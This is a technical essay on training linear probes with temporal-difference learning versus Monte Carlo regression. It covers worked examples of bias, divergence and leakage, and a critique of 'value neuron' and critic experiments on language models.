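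A reset is certain to show a 1 straight after another reset. The chance drops to 0.5 after one or two floats and 0.375 after three or four, then falls slowly towards 0.2. A fixed-length record of recent events can't keep track of this chance, because a run of floats can be longer than the record. Two predictions are enough to track it: the chance of a 1 from resetting now, and the chance of a 1 from floating once and then resetting. Each pair of values is enough to calculate the next pair. Littman and colleagues also prove that, for any system with finitely many underlying states, the probability of every other test can be calculated as a weighted sum of no more predictions than there are states.

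They designate no reward because they aim only to predict the system, not to control it. Yet their result implies that a linear probe on such a state could learn a huge range of general value functions. Suppose the cumulant depends on what the agent observes, and the policy depends only on what happens from now on. The expected cumulant at each future step is then a weighted sum of test probabilities, each of which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. The discounted total over all steps is therefore also a weighted sum of those numbers, which a linear probe can compute. The probe would succeed for the door, the exit or a flickering light on the wall, whether or not the agent was aiming at any of them.

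Sutton and Tanner (2004), in *Temporal-Difference Networks*, train predictions of this kind from one another. In the simplest network, one unit predicts the next observation and another predicts the first unit's next value, and so predicts the observation two steps ahead. Sutton and Tanner separate the "question network", the links that define what each unit should predict, from the "answer network", which calculates the predictions. In one experiment, a walker moved along a row of seven states and could see only whether it was at one of the two ends. The network learned to predict what the walker would see after each short sequence of left and right moves, and over 250,000 steps its errors approached zero. The network therefore contained the predictions an agent would need to head for an end, although the walker moved at random and was not trying to reach one.

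Schlegel and colleagues apply the idea to recurrent networks, which update their hidden state at each step, by training every hidden unit to be a general value function. In one test environment, a grid with coloured walls, the agent sees only the colour directly ahead, so in the middle of the grid it can't see which way it is facing. A hidden unit could predict whether the agent would see red if it walked straight ahead to the wall. A probe trained to predict the same event could score perfectly by copying that unit. But the agent's task is to predict which way it faces, and it gains nothing by reaching the red wall.

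*Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (White, Modayil and Sutton, 2012) refers to earlier work in which a mobile robot accurately learned thousands of predictions, in the form of general value functions, in real time. Learning these predictions does not show that the robot had thousands of goals.

Language models may develop something similar, since they are trained to predict what comes next. *Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) applies Littman and colleagues' idea to them by treating two histories as the same state if they lead to nearly the same distribution of futures. However, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that a language model might forecast a hidden process using only the most recent tokens (short pieces of text), without representing the process's state. An accurate forecast could therefore come from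 a rich internal state or a crude rule of thumb, and neither amounts to a goal.

### Predictions about paths not taken

All the numbers in the corridor tables are for an agent that keeps walking right. If the agent instead steps right half the time and stands still the other half, the discounted prediction of reaching the door from cell 0 drops from 0.81 to about 0.61. It drops even though the door hasn't moved and the agent may be just as keen to reach it.

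A more serious limit concerns places the agent never goes. Suppose there is a side room off cell 1. An agent that always walks right never enters it, so the prediction for the side room under the agent's own policy is 0 from every cell. It would be 0 for an agent that avoids the room, for one that has never noticed it, and for one that would go in if the exit were locked. An agent's goal consists partly in what it would do in such circumstances, and on-policy predictions don't cover them.

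People seem to have a similar weakness. Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues (2017) in which participants learned two routes, one ending in 10 dollars and the other in 1 dollar. The experimenters then changed the second half of each route without showing the starting points again. They swapped the rewards for some participants and the connections to the rewards for others, so in both cases the start that had led to 1 dollar now led to 10. They then asked participants which start they preferred. A learner that relied only on a successor representation would adapt to swapped rewards, because its record of where each start leads would still be correct, but it would fail when the connections changed. Participants adapted to both changes, but did significantly better with swapped rewards.

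In another version, participants' choices determined which states they visited. A learner with a good policy avoids unrewarding states, so these hardly appear in its successor representation. If it relies on that representation, it may overlook an avoided state that suddenly becomes valuable. Participants did worse in this version than when the rewards only changed places. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine stored predictions like these with a model of the world that they can consult step by step.

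Predictions under other policies fill this gap. From cell 1, the prediction for "turn into the side room" is 1, even though the agent always walks past. An agent that chooses by comparing consequences has to estimate the results of the options it rejects, while an agent with a fixed habit of going right does not. If a probe can read the results of rejected actions from the hidden state, then the hidden state contains information that a forecast of the agent's actual future lacks.

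That information could still come from several sources. *Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on language models, notes that a network trained on the board game Othello represents the current position of the pieces, and that this differs from representing the positions that would follow from moves it doesn't select. It also cites Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), who found that language models keep information about correct continuations they don't use. A hidden state might reveal such alternatives because it encodes the structure of the environment, because the network has just computed their consequences, or because the probe has learned to reconstruct them. More than one of these explanations can be true.

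Training a probe on other policies also requires data in which the agent sometimes acts as those policies would. The robot that learned how long it had before hitting an obstacle spent much of its time doing other things, but it drove forward often enough to supply examples. The corridor agent always goes right, so no recording of its behaviour includes a step into the side room. To learn what the hidden state holds about that room, an experimenter would first have to make the agent go in.

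## How temporal-difference training works and where it misleads

To train a door probe on the corridor agent, an experimenter records the agent's hidden state and the cumulant at every step of its walks. Different training rules can produce different probe weights from the same recordings, so a pattern in the probe's output may come from the training rule rather than the agent's network.

### The update, one step at a time

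In the formulas below, x is the hidden state at one step, x′ is the hidden state at the next step, and w·x is the probe's prediction, a weighted sum of the numbers in x. The probe's constant counts as the weight on an extra number that always equals 1. After each step, TD learning calculates the TD error

δ = c + γ w·x′ − w·x

and changes the weights by

w ← w + α δ x

Here c is the cumulant that has just arrived, and α is the step size, a small positive number. The first two terms of δ, c + γ w·x′, form the target. Because the target includes the next prediction, Sutton and Tanner describe the idea as "learning a guess from a guess". When an episode ends, the next prediction counts as 0. If the target is higher than the current prediction, δ is positive and the update raises that prediction.

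Suppose the corridor agent's hidden state again marks its current cell with a 1, all the weights start at 0, and α is 1. On the first walk, δ is 0 until the agent steps from cell 2 into the doorway, when δ is 1 and the weight for cell 2 becomes 1. On the second walk, the step from cell 1 to cell 2 gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the weight for cell 1 becomes 0.9. The third walk sets the weight for cell 0 to 0.81, which completes the door column of the first table.

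The target also depends on w, but TD learning treats it as a fixed number when adjusting the weights. The aim is to correct the earlier prediction using the later one, which is closer to the outcome. Sutton, who proposed the general method in 1988, traces it to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which used the difference between its evaluations of two successive positions to correct the earlier evaluation.

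### Two alternatives and a compromise

Monte Carlo regression waits until the episode has finished, calculates the return G that followed each step, and moves each prediction towards it:

w ← w + α (G − w·x) x

In the corridor with α = 1, a single walk makes all three door predictions correct, because the returns from cells 0, 1 and 2 are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. But when outcomes are partly random, each return includes all the luck between that step and the end of the episode, so the probe needs many episodes to average it out.

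TD(λ) is a family of rules between these two. It keeps a fading sum of recent hidden states, called the eligibility vector z, and uses it in place of x:

z ← γλ z + x

w ← w + α δ z

Each TD error now also corrects predictions from several steps earlier. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back the correction reaches. With λ = 0, z is just x, and the rule is ordinary TD. With λ = 1 the result is Monte Carlo regression in instalments. To see why, hold the weights constant during an episode and add up the TD errors from step t onwards:

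δ_t + γ δ_(t+1) + γ² δ_(t+2) + … = G_t − w·x_t

Every later prediction appears in this sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the return and the first prediction remain.

Leemon Baird's 1995 paper on residual algorithms studied another approach, which is to choose the weights that make the squared TD error as small as possible. This means following the gradient through both predictions in δ:

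w ← w + α δ (x − γ x′)

The earlier and later predictions move towards each other. *Deep Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this a true gradient method and calls ordinary TD "semi-gradient". Under mild conditions, a true gradient method is guaranteed to converge to at least a local minimum of its error.

The formula for the objective is a sum of squared TD errors whether or not the experimenter holds the target fixed, so a description of a probe has to include whether the target was fixed. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) use such a sum to train value probes on language models in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*.

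### Two states and three answers

The rules can give different results even in a very small example. State A always leads to state B, and B ends the episode with a cumulant of 1. Without discounting (γ = 1), the true value of both states is 1. The hidden state is a single number, 1 in A and 2 in B. The probe has one weight, w, and no constant, so it predicts w in A and 2w in B, and no value of w makes both predictions correct.

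Each rule stops at a different weight:

Monte Carlo: (1 − w) × 1 + (1 − 2w) × 2 = 0, so w = 0.6

TD: (2w − w) × 1 + (1 − 2w) × 2 = 0, so w = 2/3

Squared TD error: (2w − w)² + (1 − 2w)² is smallest at w = 0.4

| Training rule | Prediction in A | Prediction in B | Sum of squared prediction errors | Sum of squared TD errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| TD | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
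| Squared TD error | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The rows use the same hidden states and differ only in the readout. The probe with the smallest TD errors makes the worst predictions, so a low TD error on its own is poor evidence that a probe has found the value.

TD is not the best method on either measure. It settles where refitting the probe to its own targets leaves the probe unchanged. At w = 2/3, the targets are 4/3 for A and 1 for B, and the best single weight for those targets is again 2/3. *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) proves that TD with a linear readout settles at such a point under conditions described below.

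All three probes also predict twice as much value at B as at A, although the true value is the same at both. The prediction doubles because the feature doubles from A to B. If the probe also had a constant term, all three rules would give the exact answer, with w equal to 0 and the constant equal to 1.

The disagreement can be much larger. *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning* (Bertsekas, 1995) uses a process that moves one state per step down a chain numbered from 50 to 0. The probe's only feature is the state number. In one version, the only signal is a 1 on the last step, so the true undiscounted sum is 1 from every state. At state 50, a probe trained by Monte Carlo predicts about 1.5, while one trained by TD predicts about 0.04. An experimenter relying on TD might conclude that the network held no signal.

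In the other version, every step adds 1 to the sum except the first, which adds −49. The true sum therefore equals the state number everywhere except at state 50, where it is 0. Monte Carlo gives the feature a weight of 0.94, and TD gives it −0.96. At state 49, where the true sum is 49, the TD probe predicts about −47. Minimising the squared TD error gives a weight of 0, which is also a poor answer, but Bertsekas points out that it is much better than TD's. In the two-state example, TD did better than minimising the squared TD error.

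### When the next step is random

Minimising the squared TD error has a further problem when the same state can lead to different next states. The average squared TD error from a state has two parts:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ)

The first part is 0 when the prediction is right on average. The second part is the spread of δ over the possible next steps, which is not a mistake in the prediction. But the spread depends on the weights, so training reduces it too.

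Suppose A leads to B or C with equal probability, B ends with a cumulant of 1, C ends with 0, and γ is again 1. This time the probe has a separate weight for each state, so it can represent the true values of 0.5, 1 and 0. Given enough data, Monte Carlo and TD both converge to these values. Minimising the squared TD error instead gives 0.5 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. At the true values, every step out of A produces an error of 0.5 or −0.5, and training can shrink these errors by moving the values of B and C towards A's. This creates smaller errors at the end of the episode, but the total squared error per episode falls from 0.25 to 0.125.

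To remove this bias, an experimenter needs two independent samples of the next state from the same starting state, one to calculate δ and the other to calculate the gradient. Researchers call this requirement the double-sampling problem. A recording contains only one next state for each step, but with a simulator or a language model, the experimenter can return to the same point and sample again, which takes more compute. Bertsekas concludes that the single-sample version seems unsuitable for chains with random transitions.

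The bias appears at the moment that most interests someone interpreting the probe, when the process reaches B and the outcome becomes certain. An accurate probe would jump from 0.5 to 1, but the biased probe rises only to 0.75, so the agent still looks unsure.

### How wrong can TD be?

For ordinary TD, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy limit the damage that a poor fit can do. Let the best linear error be the smallest error that any weighted sum of the features can achieve. Then

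error of TD ≤ 1/√(1 − γ²) × best linear error

Both errors are root-mean-square errors over states, weighted by how often the agent visits each state. The theorem has the looser factor 1/(1 − γ), and a footnote gives the tighter one.

| Discount factor | Average horizon in steps | Largest factor by which TD can multiply the best linear error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 7.1 |
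| 0.99999 | 100,000 | 224 |

If a weighted sum can predict the value exactly, the best linear error is 0 and TD finds the exact answer. When the fit is imperfect, the guarantee on TD's error is weakest for discount factors near 1, which an experimenter needs for predictions that reach across a long text.

A larger λ tightens the bound. At γ = 0.99, the factor falls from 7.1 to about 2.4 when λ is 0.9, and to 1 when λ is 1.

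The result depends on several assumptions. The process must be a Markov chain, meaning that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and the agent's policy must stay fixed. The chain must settle into visiting each state with a stable, nonzero long-run frequency, and the cumulant must have finite variance. Training must visit states in the order and with the frequencies that the process produces. The readout must be a weighted sum of fixed features, γ must be below 1, and the step sizes must shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy mention that their approach extends to episodes that end.

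A linear probe on a frozen network meets the requirement for fixed features, as long as the experimenter defines the state to include everything that affects the future. For a language model, the state can be the whole text so far. The theorem doesn't cover a probe with its own hidden layer or a probe on an agent that is still learning.

The bound gives the worst case. *Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (Penedones, Vincent and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which the same reasoning allows the error to be multiplied by the same factor, but the error isn't multiplied at all. A discount factor of 0.99999 is therefore a reason to check a TD probe against another method, but it doesn't show that the probe is wrong.

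### Weights that grow without limit

TD can also fail to converge when it combines bootstrapping, off-policy data, and a readout that cannot set each state's prediction separately. Data is off-policy when its states occur at different rates than they would under the policy being evaluated.

In the two-state example, suppose the probe's weight is positive. Each update from A compares the prediction w with the target 2w and raises the weight by αw. This raises the target by twice as much as the prediction, so the next update from A is larger. Updates from B stop this growth, because they compare 2w with the real outcome. In ordinary data A and B appear equally often, and the weight settles at 2/3.

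But if an experimenter resamples the recordings so that 90 per cent of the updates come from A, the average update is proportional to 0.2 + 0.5w. This is positive when w starts at 0 and grows as w grows, so the weight never stops increasing. The same happens whenever A supplies more than 80 per cent of the updates. Monte Carlo regression on the resampled data counts A more heavily and settles at 0.85.

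Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that for any fixed frequencies an experimenter uses to sample states, there is a Markov chain and a linear readout for which TD diverges. Shuffling the recorded steps is safe as long as each state keeps its natural share of the data, but dropping steps that look repetitive or balancing the data by position can change those shares.

The problem also affects predictions about paths the agent doesn't usually take, such as the turn into the side room. TD is not generally guaranteed to learn predictions about one policy from data produced by another.

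Nonlinear readouts can also make TD diverge, even when the data are on-policy. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy describe a chain of three states in which every cumulant is 0 and one parameter determines all the predictions. The possible predictions form a spiral, and TD moves outwards along it forever. They call the example "somewhat contrived" and offer it as a warning, not as a reason to ban all nonlinear readouts. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) avoid such instabilities in their robot probes by using Monte Carlo targets, accepting that these are noisier.

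### A preference for steady features

Even when TD settles, it doesn't weigh features in the same way as Monte Carlo. Suppose episodes last ten steps and end with a cumulant of +1 or −1, equally often, and γ is 1. At every step, one number in the hidden state equals the coming outcome plus fresh random noise with a variance of 0.1. A probe that reads this number alone gets these weights:

Monte Carlo: 1 / (1 + 0.1) = 0.91

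TD: 1 / (1 + 10 × 0.1) = 0.5

Squared TD error: 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) = 0.34

If the noise is the same size but constant within each episode, all three rules give the number a weight of 0.91. The flickering number predicts the outcome equally well at any single step, but TD gives it little more than half that weight. In episodes of 100 steps, TD would give the flickering number a weight of only 0.09.

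The reason is that bootstrapping trains the prediction at one step to match the prediction at the next, and flicker makes them differ. When γ is 1, a prediction that stays constant during an episode produces no TD error until the end. Bootstrapping alone therefore doesn't stop a probe from relying on fixed properties of the question, such as its difficulty. This complicates one argument for TD, which Xu and colleagues prefer partly because direct regression on the final reward can rely on such properties.

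Penedones and colleagues report a formula, due to Yann Ollivier, that makes this preference exact for one class of processes. In a reversible process, the agent moves from any state s to s′ as often as it moves back. For such a process, TD minimises

γ × (error in the differences between successive values) + (1 − γ) × (error in the values themselves)

When errors are squared and averaged over visits, a discount factor of 0.99 puts 99 per cent of the weight on the differences. Adding the same amount to every prediction leaves the differences unchanged, so TD penalises that mistake only lightly. The formula doesn't apply exactly to the corridor walk or to writing text, because neither is reversible.

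### Ramps that the agent did not compute

Because each prediction depends on the next, a mistake in one state spreads to the states before it. Suppose a corridor probe can fit cells 0 and 1 freely, but the features force its door prediction in cell 2 to be 0.5 too high. Monte Carlo training would still produce correct predictions in cells 0 and 1, while TD training would make the prediction 0.45 too high in cell 1 and 0.405 too high in cell 0.

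This trail of errors has the same shape as real anticipation, because a network that tracked an event a few steps ahead would also produce a signal that rose by a factor of 1/0.9 at each step. Someone who saw this ramp in a TD probe's output could easily think that the agent was anticipating an event, when the probe had only copied one bad estimate to earlier steps.

Penedones and colleagues call this leakage propagation and demonstrate it with an agent that moves at random in a two-dimensional space with walls. One layout has two separate rooms, with a reward zone only in the lower room, so every position in the upper room has a value of 0. They trained value estimates on 100 walks and compared them with averages from 1,000 simulated walks at each point of a grid. Points on opposite sides of the wall can have nearly the same coordinates but very different values, and a network that takes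 coordinates as input blurs those values together. The resulting errors stayed close to the wall with Monte Carlo but spread well into the upper room with TD, making that room seem to have value even though the agent couldn't reach any reward from it.

They also calculate the effect exactly in a simple chain. States are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, the process moves randomly up or down with a tendency to move down, and every reward is 0. If the estimate for state 0 is fixed at 1 instead of 0, TD's estimates for the other states fall gradually with distance from state 0. When the chance of moving up is 0.4, the estimate five states away is 0.21 with γ = 0.9 and 0.80 with γ = 0.99. Monte Carlo would give 0 in both cases.

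This problem arises when a probe has trouble distinguishing hidden states that lead to different futures, as can happen with two versions of a mathematical solution that differ by one minus sign. A sudden change in value over time doesn't cause it by itself. Value often drops sharply just after an agent collects a reward, and a probe can track the drop if the hidden states before and after it are very different.

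### What bootstrapping buys

Despite these problems, researchers use TD because it often learns more from the same data. Sutton and Tanner compared it with Monte Carlo on their seven-state random walk, predicting what the walker would see a given number of steps later. After 50 steps of data, both methods had a typical error of 0.205 for predictions one step ahead. For predictions 25 steps ahead, Monte Carlo's error was 0.297 and TD's was 0.129. For predictions conditional on particular sequences of up to four actions, 53 per cent of Monte Carlo's were wrong after 50 steps, compared with 17 per cent of TD's.

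These results come from training repeatedly on the whole data set until the weights settled. When the two methods predicted what would happen under random movement and updated their weights after each step, neither was clearly better. The features also gave each state its own weight, so there were no errors from a poor fit for TD to spread from one state's prediction to another's.

TD's advantage over Monte Carlo is that it can estimate a state's value using outcomes from episodes that never visited that state. If 20 recorded episodes pass through state A, Monte Carlo estimates A's value from those 20 outcomes alone. If those episodes then pass through states that many other episodes also visit, TD can use the other episodes' outcomes too. *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (Maystre, Barello and colleagues, 2025) adapts an example in which a process moves through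 several layers of W states each, with the next state picked at random at every step. With enough data, the TD-style estimate for a state in the first layer has an expected squared error 1/W as large as that of an estimate made directly from outcomes.

Maystre and colleagues apply the idea to text classifiers that must guess a text's category before reading all of it. The usual method trains the guess after every token to match the final label. Their method trains each guess towards a weighted average of later guesses and the final label, as in TD(λ). They tested both on a language model with 125 million parameters. The table gives the percentage of texts each method classified correctly.

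| Dataset | First 4 tokens, usual method | First 4 tokens, temporal consistency | Whole text, usual method | Whole text, temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHSUMED (medical topics) | 30.5 | 33.7 | 81.1 | 81.8 |
| Newsgroups | 27.7 | 33.4 | 89.0 | 88.5 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 63.5 | 64.7 | 94.4 | 94.9 |
| AG News | 80.0 | 81.4 | 94.8 | 95.0 |

The gains are largest near the start of a text, where the final label is a noisy target because much of the text is still to come. On OHSUMED, the usual method needed a model about ten times larger to match the new method. The best setting for whole texts had an average lookahead of 5 to 50 tokens, so some bootstrapping helped, but pure TD was not best.

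The researchers also trained classifiers to predict whether a small language model would solve a school mathematics problem correctly, before it had finished writing the solution. After only eight tokens, the new method ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one almost 70 per cent of the time. The training data contained one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, so judging only a problem's difficulty would not have helped a classifier on that data.

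This is good evidence that temporal consistency improves prediction, but weaker evidence about probes, because Maystre and colleagues trained the whole language model along with the readout. The hidden states could therefore change to suit the task, while a probe has to work with hidden states that it can't change. Successive predictions were also closer together under the new method, but the training objective rewards that, so smooth output from a TD probe can't count as a discovery about the network.

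Whether TD or Monte Carlo works better depends on the task. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) refers to linear problems where TD is provably better and others where it is provably worse.

### Fitting both probes

Because neither method is always better, an experimenter should train both a TD probe and a Monte Carlo probe on the same hidden states. The network is identical, so any disagreement comes from the probes. The experimenter should then compare how accurately the probes predict returns in episodes that neither has seen. Comparing their TD errors instead would favour smooth predictions over accurate ones.

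When the temporal-difference and Monte Carlo probes disagree, training both on more episodes helps to explain why. If the Monte Carlo probe is merely noisy, the two should move closer together. If they stay apart, the likely cause is that no weighted sum of the hidden state fits the true value, and the two methods give different approximations. Training more probes with λ between 0 and 1 shows how the readout changes from one approximation to the other. A ramp that fades as λ rises probably comes from bootstrapping.

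If Monte Carlo and TD training produce similar predictions, the training rule is probably not distorting them, but the predictions can still be wrong. In the two-state example, both methods produced a prediction that doubled from A to B, because the feature doubled and the probe had no constant term. Averaging the recorded returns separately for each state, without a probe, would have given the correct value of 1 for both states.

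## Value and prediction-error neurons in language models

Xu and colleagues apply TD training to language models. They treat the text so far as the state and each new token as an action, and they give a reward of 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The value of an unfinished answer is then roughly the probability that the model, writing as it normally does, will reach the right answer. They report that less than 1 per cent of the numbers in a hidden state are enough to predict this value, and they call those numbers "value neurons". A second group, the "dopamine neurons", is named after brain cells whose firing tracks the difference between expected and received reward. Each neuron in either group is one number in the hidden state, and the biological names are an analogy.

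### A probe for the chance of a correct answer

The value probe is a small neural network. It computes 1,024 weighted sums of the hidden state, sets the negative ones to zero, and takes a weighted sum of what remains. This gives it more room than a linear probe to work something out for itself. Training minimises the sum of squared TD errors over an answer:

δ_t = γ V(s_t) − V(s_(t−1)) for each token

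δ_(T+1) = r − V(s_T) at the end

Here s_t is the text after t tokens, T is the length of the answer and r is the reward. The discount factor is 0.99999, so a reward 1,000 tokens away keeps about 99% of its value.

Xu and colleagues don't say whether they hold the later prediction, V(s_t), fixed when they adjust the probe, as in ordinary TD learning. If they don't hold it fixed, the probe has the bias that pulls the predictions for good and bad continuations towards each other.

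Why should a language model represent its chance of success at all? As motivation, though not as proof, they offer a formula for an idealised policy that balances reward against randomness:

log π(a|s) = (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ

Q(s, a) is the value of choosing token a and then continuing, and τ sets how random the policy is. The policy favours tokens with higher Q, but Q and V appear in the formula only as a difference, so adding the same amount to both leaves every probability unchanged. A model could therefore choose well between tokens without representing how likely it is to succeed overall.

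### A reading taken before the first word

The main test uses the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything. It measures AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a randomly chosen question the model later answers correctly than to one it gets wrong. Guessing scores 0.5. Averaged over four models, the value probe scores 0.67 and question length scores 0.62. For one model, question length is the better predictor.

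At this point the hidden state can reflect only the question and how well the model can be expected to handle it, so TD training can't stop the probe from relying on fixed properties of the question.

TD training also seems to add little here. An earlier version of the paper reports a rank correlation of 0.47 between the probe's predictions and the share of 32 attempts that the model got right on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A probe that predicts correctness from the whole hidden state, using a method by Cencerrado and colleagues (2025), reached 0.46. The model's ratings of its own confidence reached only 0.08, so the hidden states contain information about success that the model's stated confidence leaves out.

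The AUC is mostly above 0.8 when the probe reads the last token of a finished answer. By then the model has written out all its reasoning, and the probe could be responding to signs of trouble in the text.

Even a probe that read the value perfectly would not reveal the model's goal, because the experimenters chose the reward. If they had instead given a reward of 1 for a wrong answer, the true value would be almost exactly one minus the old value, and a probe could reach the same AUC by reversing the sign of its output. That probe would not be evidence that the model wanted to fail, and the original is no better evidence that it wants to succeed, because both would read the same forecast of whether the answer will be correct.

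### Critics that learn how hard the question is

A value estimate can do well across many questions while containing almost no information about how a particular answer is going. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for training language models by reinforcement learning, uses a second network called a critic to estimate the value at every token. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested how accurate those estimates are. They collected about 5,000 unfinished answers to roughly 1,000 mathematics problems, had the model complete each one 20 times, and used the share of correct completions as the reference value.

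| Estimate of the value | Average error |
|---|---|
| Average reward of 40 answers to the same question | 0.164 |
| Critic on unseen data, λ = 0.95 | 0.169 |
| Critic on unseen data, λ = 1 | 0.161 |
| Critic on its own training data, λ = 0.95 | 0.158 |
| Critic on its own training data, λ = 1 | 0.152 |

The estimate in the first row depends only on the question, so it is the same for every token of every answer. The critic did no better than this estimate on unseen data. Its estimates were also close to the group average, which suggests that it had mostly learned how hard each question was.

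Part of every error in the table comes from the reference values, which are estimated from only 20 completions each. Even a perfect estimator would show an average error of about 0.09 on answers with an even chance of success. Monte Carlo training (λ = 1) gave nearly the same result as TD training, so bootstrapping can't fully explain the collapse, which Chen and colleagues describe as a weakness of TD-based critics.

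The hidden states contain finer information that the critic failed to extract but a fairly simple comparison can find. Hista, one of the methods Chen and colleagues propose, estimates the value of an unfinished answer by averaging the final rewards of other answers, giving more weight to those with similar hidden states. It beat the group average in every domain they tested.

A TD probe could fail in the same way and still have a respectable AUC, because the AUC pools many questions. A more demanding test would check whether the probe ranks the promising answers to a single question above the others. The probe couldn't use the question's length or difficulty to separate them, since both are the same for every answer.

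*Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) replaces the critic with a linear probe on the hidden states of the model being trained. The probe also receives the average uncertainty of the tokens the model wrote. It learns from Monte Carlo targets, without bootstrapping. For each answer, the target is the average reward of the other answers to the same question, so the probe is designed to estimate the value of the question.

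Tests of the probe covered four models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, and tasks that included mathematics, coding and the use of software tools. The probe was competitive with a separately trained critic as large as the model, and often more accurate. But it had an advantage, because it could read hidden states from a complete answer and the critic in this comparison could not.

The title of their paper might suggest that the model judges its own work, but it is the training algorithm that uses the probe's output. In its basic form, the algorithm changes the model in proportion to

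(R − b) ∇ log π(y|x)

where R is the reward for answer y to question x, b is the probe's prediction, and the last term is the change in weights that makes y more likely. Choi and colleagues calculate b from a different answer to the same question, so that it is independent of y. The average of b ∇ log π(y|x) is then exactly zero. Whatever the probe predicts, the average update stays the same, and a good prediction only makes individual updates less noisy. The value estimate makes training more stable, but the reward alone determines which answers training favours. The model doesn't receive the probe's output while it writes, either.

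### Removing one per cent of the hidden state

To find the value neurons, Xu and colleagues rank the numbers in the hidden state by the total size of the probe's weights on each one, then discard the lowest-ranked. In a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's language model Qwen, the AUC hardly fell when they discarded 99 per cent. The remaining 1 per cent are therefore enough to predict almost as well, but the discarded numbers may also hold the information, because a hidden state can store it in several places. The ranking also depends on how much each number varies, since one that varies only slightly needs a larger weight to have the same effect on the prediction.

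They then set the top 1 per cent to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained by reinforcement learning to give correct answers. The intact model solves 75.2 per cent of the MATH500 problems. The table gives the percentage solved after each removal. The column for the final-reward probe, which learned to predict the outcome without TD, comes from the earlier version of the paper.

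| Layer | Top 1% from TD probe | Top 1% from final-reward probe | Top 1% from next-token probe | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 74.8 | 76.4 | 77.0 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 69.0 | 76.8 | 73.4 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 53.6 | 77.4 | 73.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 68.2 | 75.2 | 74.4 |

Removing the layer 2 neurons also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent, and on ARC, a set of science questions, from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent. On two tests of factual recall, accuracy rose from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one and fell from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on the other.

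The model clearly depends on something in these numbers to do mathematics, but there are reasons to doubt that it is the expected reward. The TD probe and the final-reward probe both learn to predict whether the answer will be correct, but removing the numbers that the TD probe relies on reduces the model's performance far more than removing those that the final-reward probe relies on. If the model depended on its forecast of success, removing either set should have reduced performance badly. TD also favours features that stay steady from token to token, so it may have picked out numbers that hold stable information about the task.

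The drop from 75.2 to 1.2 per cent is also suspiciously large. A student who can't tell how an exam is going can still do the sums, so a model that drops this far has lost much more than its estimate of how well it will do.

The contrast with factual recall also does not show that the numbers are specific to reward. Factual answers are usually short, while a worked solution can run to hundreds of tokens. Suppose the removal caused a fatal error once in every thousand tokens. An answer of 10 tokens would avoid such an error 99 per cent of the time, but one of 1,000 tokens would avoid it only 37 per cent of the time. A better comparison would be a long task that needs little reasoning, such as copying out a document.

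Xu and colleagues call the evidence from these experiments preliminary and write that value neurons "might be" necessary for reasoning. They name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons, and the selected neurons might overlap with unusually large activations found throughout the network. In layer 2, they also removed four kinds of components that earlier research had linked to extreme activations or outsized influence. The most damaging of these removals lowered the MATH500 score by 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for the value neurons, so activation size alone probably doesn't explain the result in that layer.

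*Refit the Probe* (2026) describes experiments with a closer control. They remove a probe's direction from the hidden state and compare the damage with the damage from removing random directions whose variance is within 20 per cent of the probe's. This tests whether removing any equally active direction would do as much harm. Choosing 1 per cent of the neurons at random doesn't test this, because most of those neurons may vary much less than the ones the probe relies on.

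The value neurons also seem to predate the reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues compared the top 1 per cent in the base model, before that training, with the top 1 per cent in two models derived from it. The base model shared about 44 per cent of these neurons with each derived model (overlap scores of 0.283 and 0.290), where chance would give about 1 per cent. The two derived models shared only 38 per cent with each other. Many of these neurons therefore can't be a product of the training that rewarded correct answers. They could have helped the base model predict text, since a muddled argument tends to be followed by different text than a sound one.

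Xu and colleagues have not tested models larger than 32 billion parameters or tasks without a clear reward, such as open-ended writing. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication.

### Prediction errors within an answer

The dopamine probe concerns how an answer develops, so it avoids some of the problems with readings taken before the answer starts. Although its target is a TD error, its training is ordinary regression. Xu and colleagues split each answer into paragraphs and have the model finish the answer several times from the end of each one. The share of correct completions estimates the value at that point, and the change from one paragraph to the next is the TD error:

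δ_t = γ V̂(s_t) − V̂(s_(t−1))

V̂ is the estimate from the completions. The probe learns to predict δ_t from the average hidden state over the paragraph. Training uses only paragraphs where δ_t is above 0.3 or below −0.3, roughly those where the chance of success changed by more than 30 percentage points. This filter removes many changes that could be sampling noise, but it also removes most of the gradual progress in an answer.

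The predictions are weakly informative. Averaged over the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, their rank correlation with TD error was 0.281 at a threshold of 0.3 and 0.152 at a threshold of 0.1.

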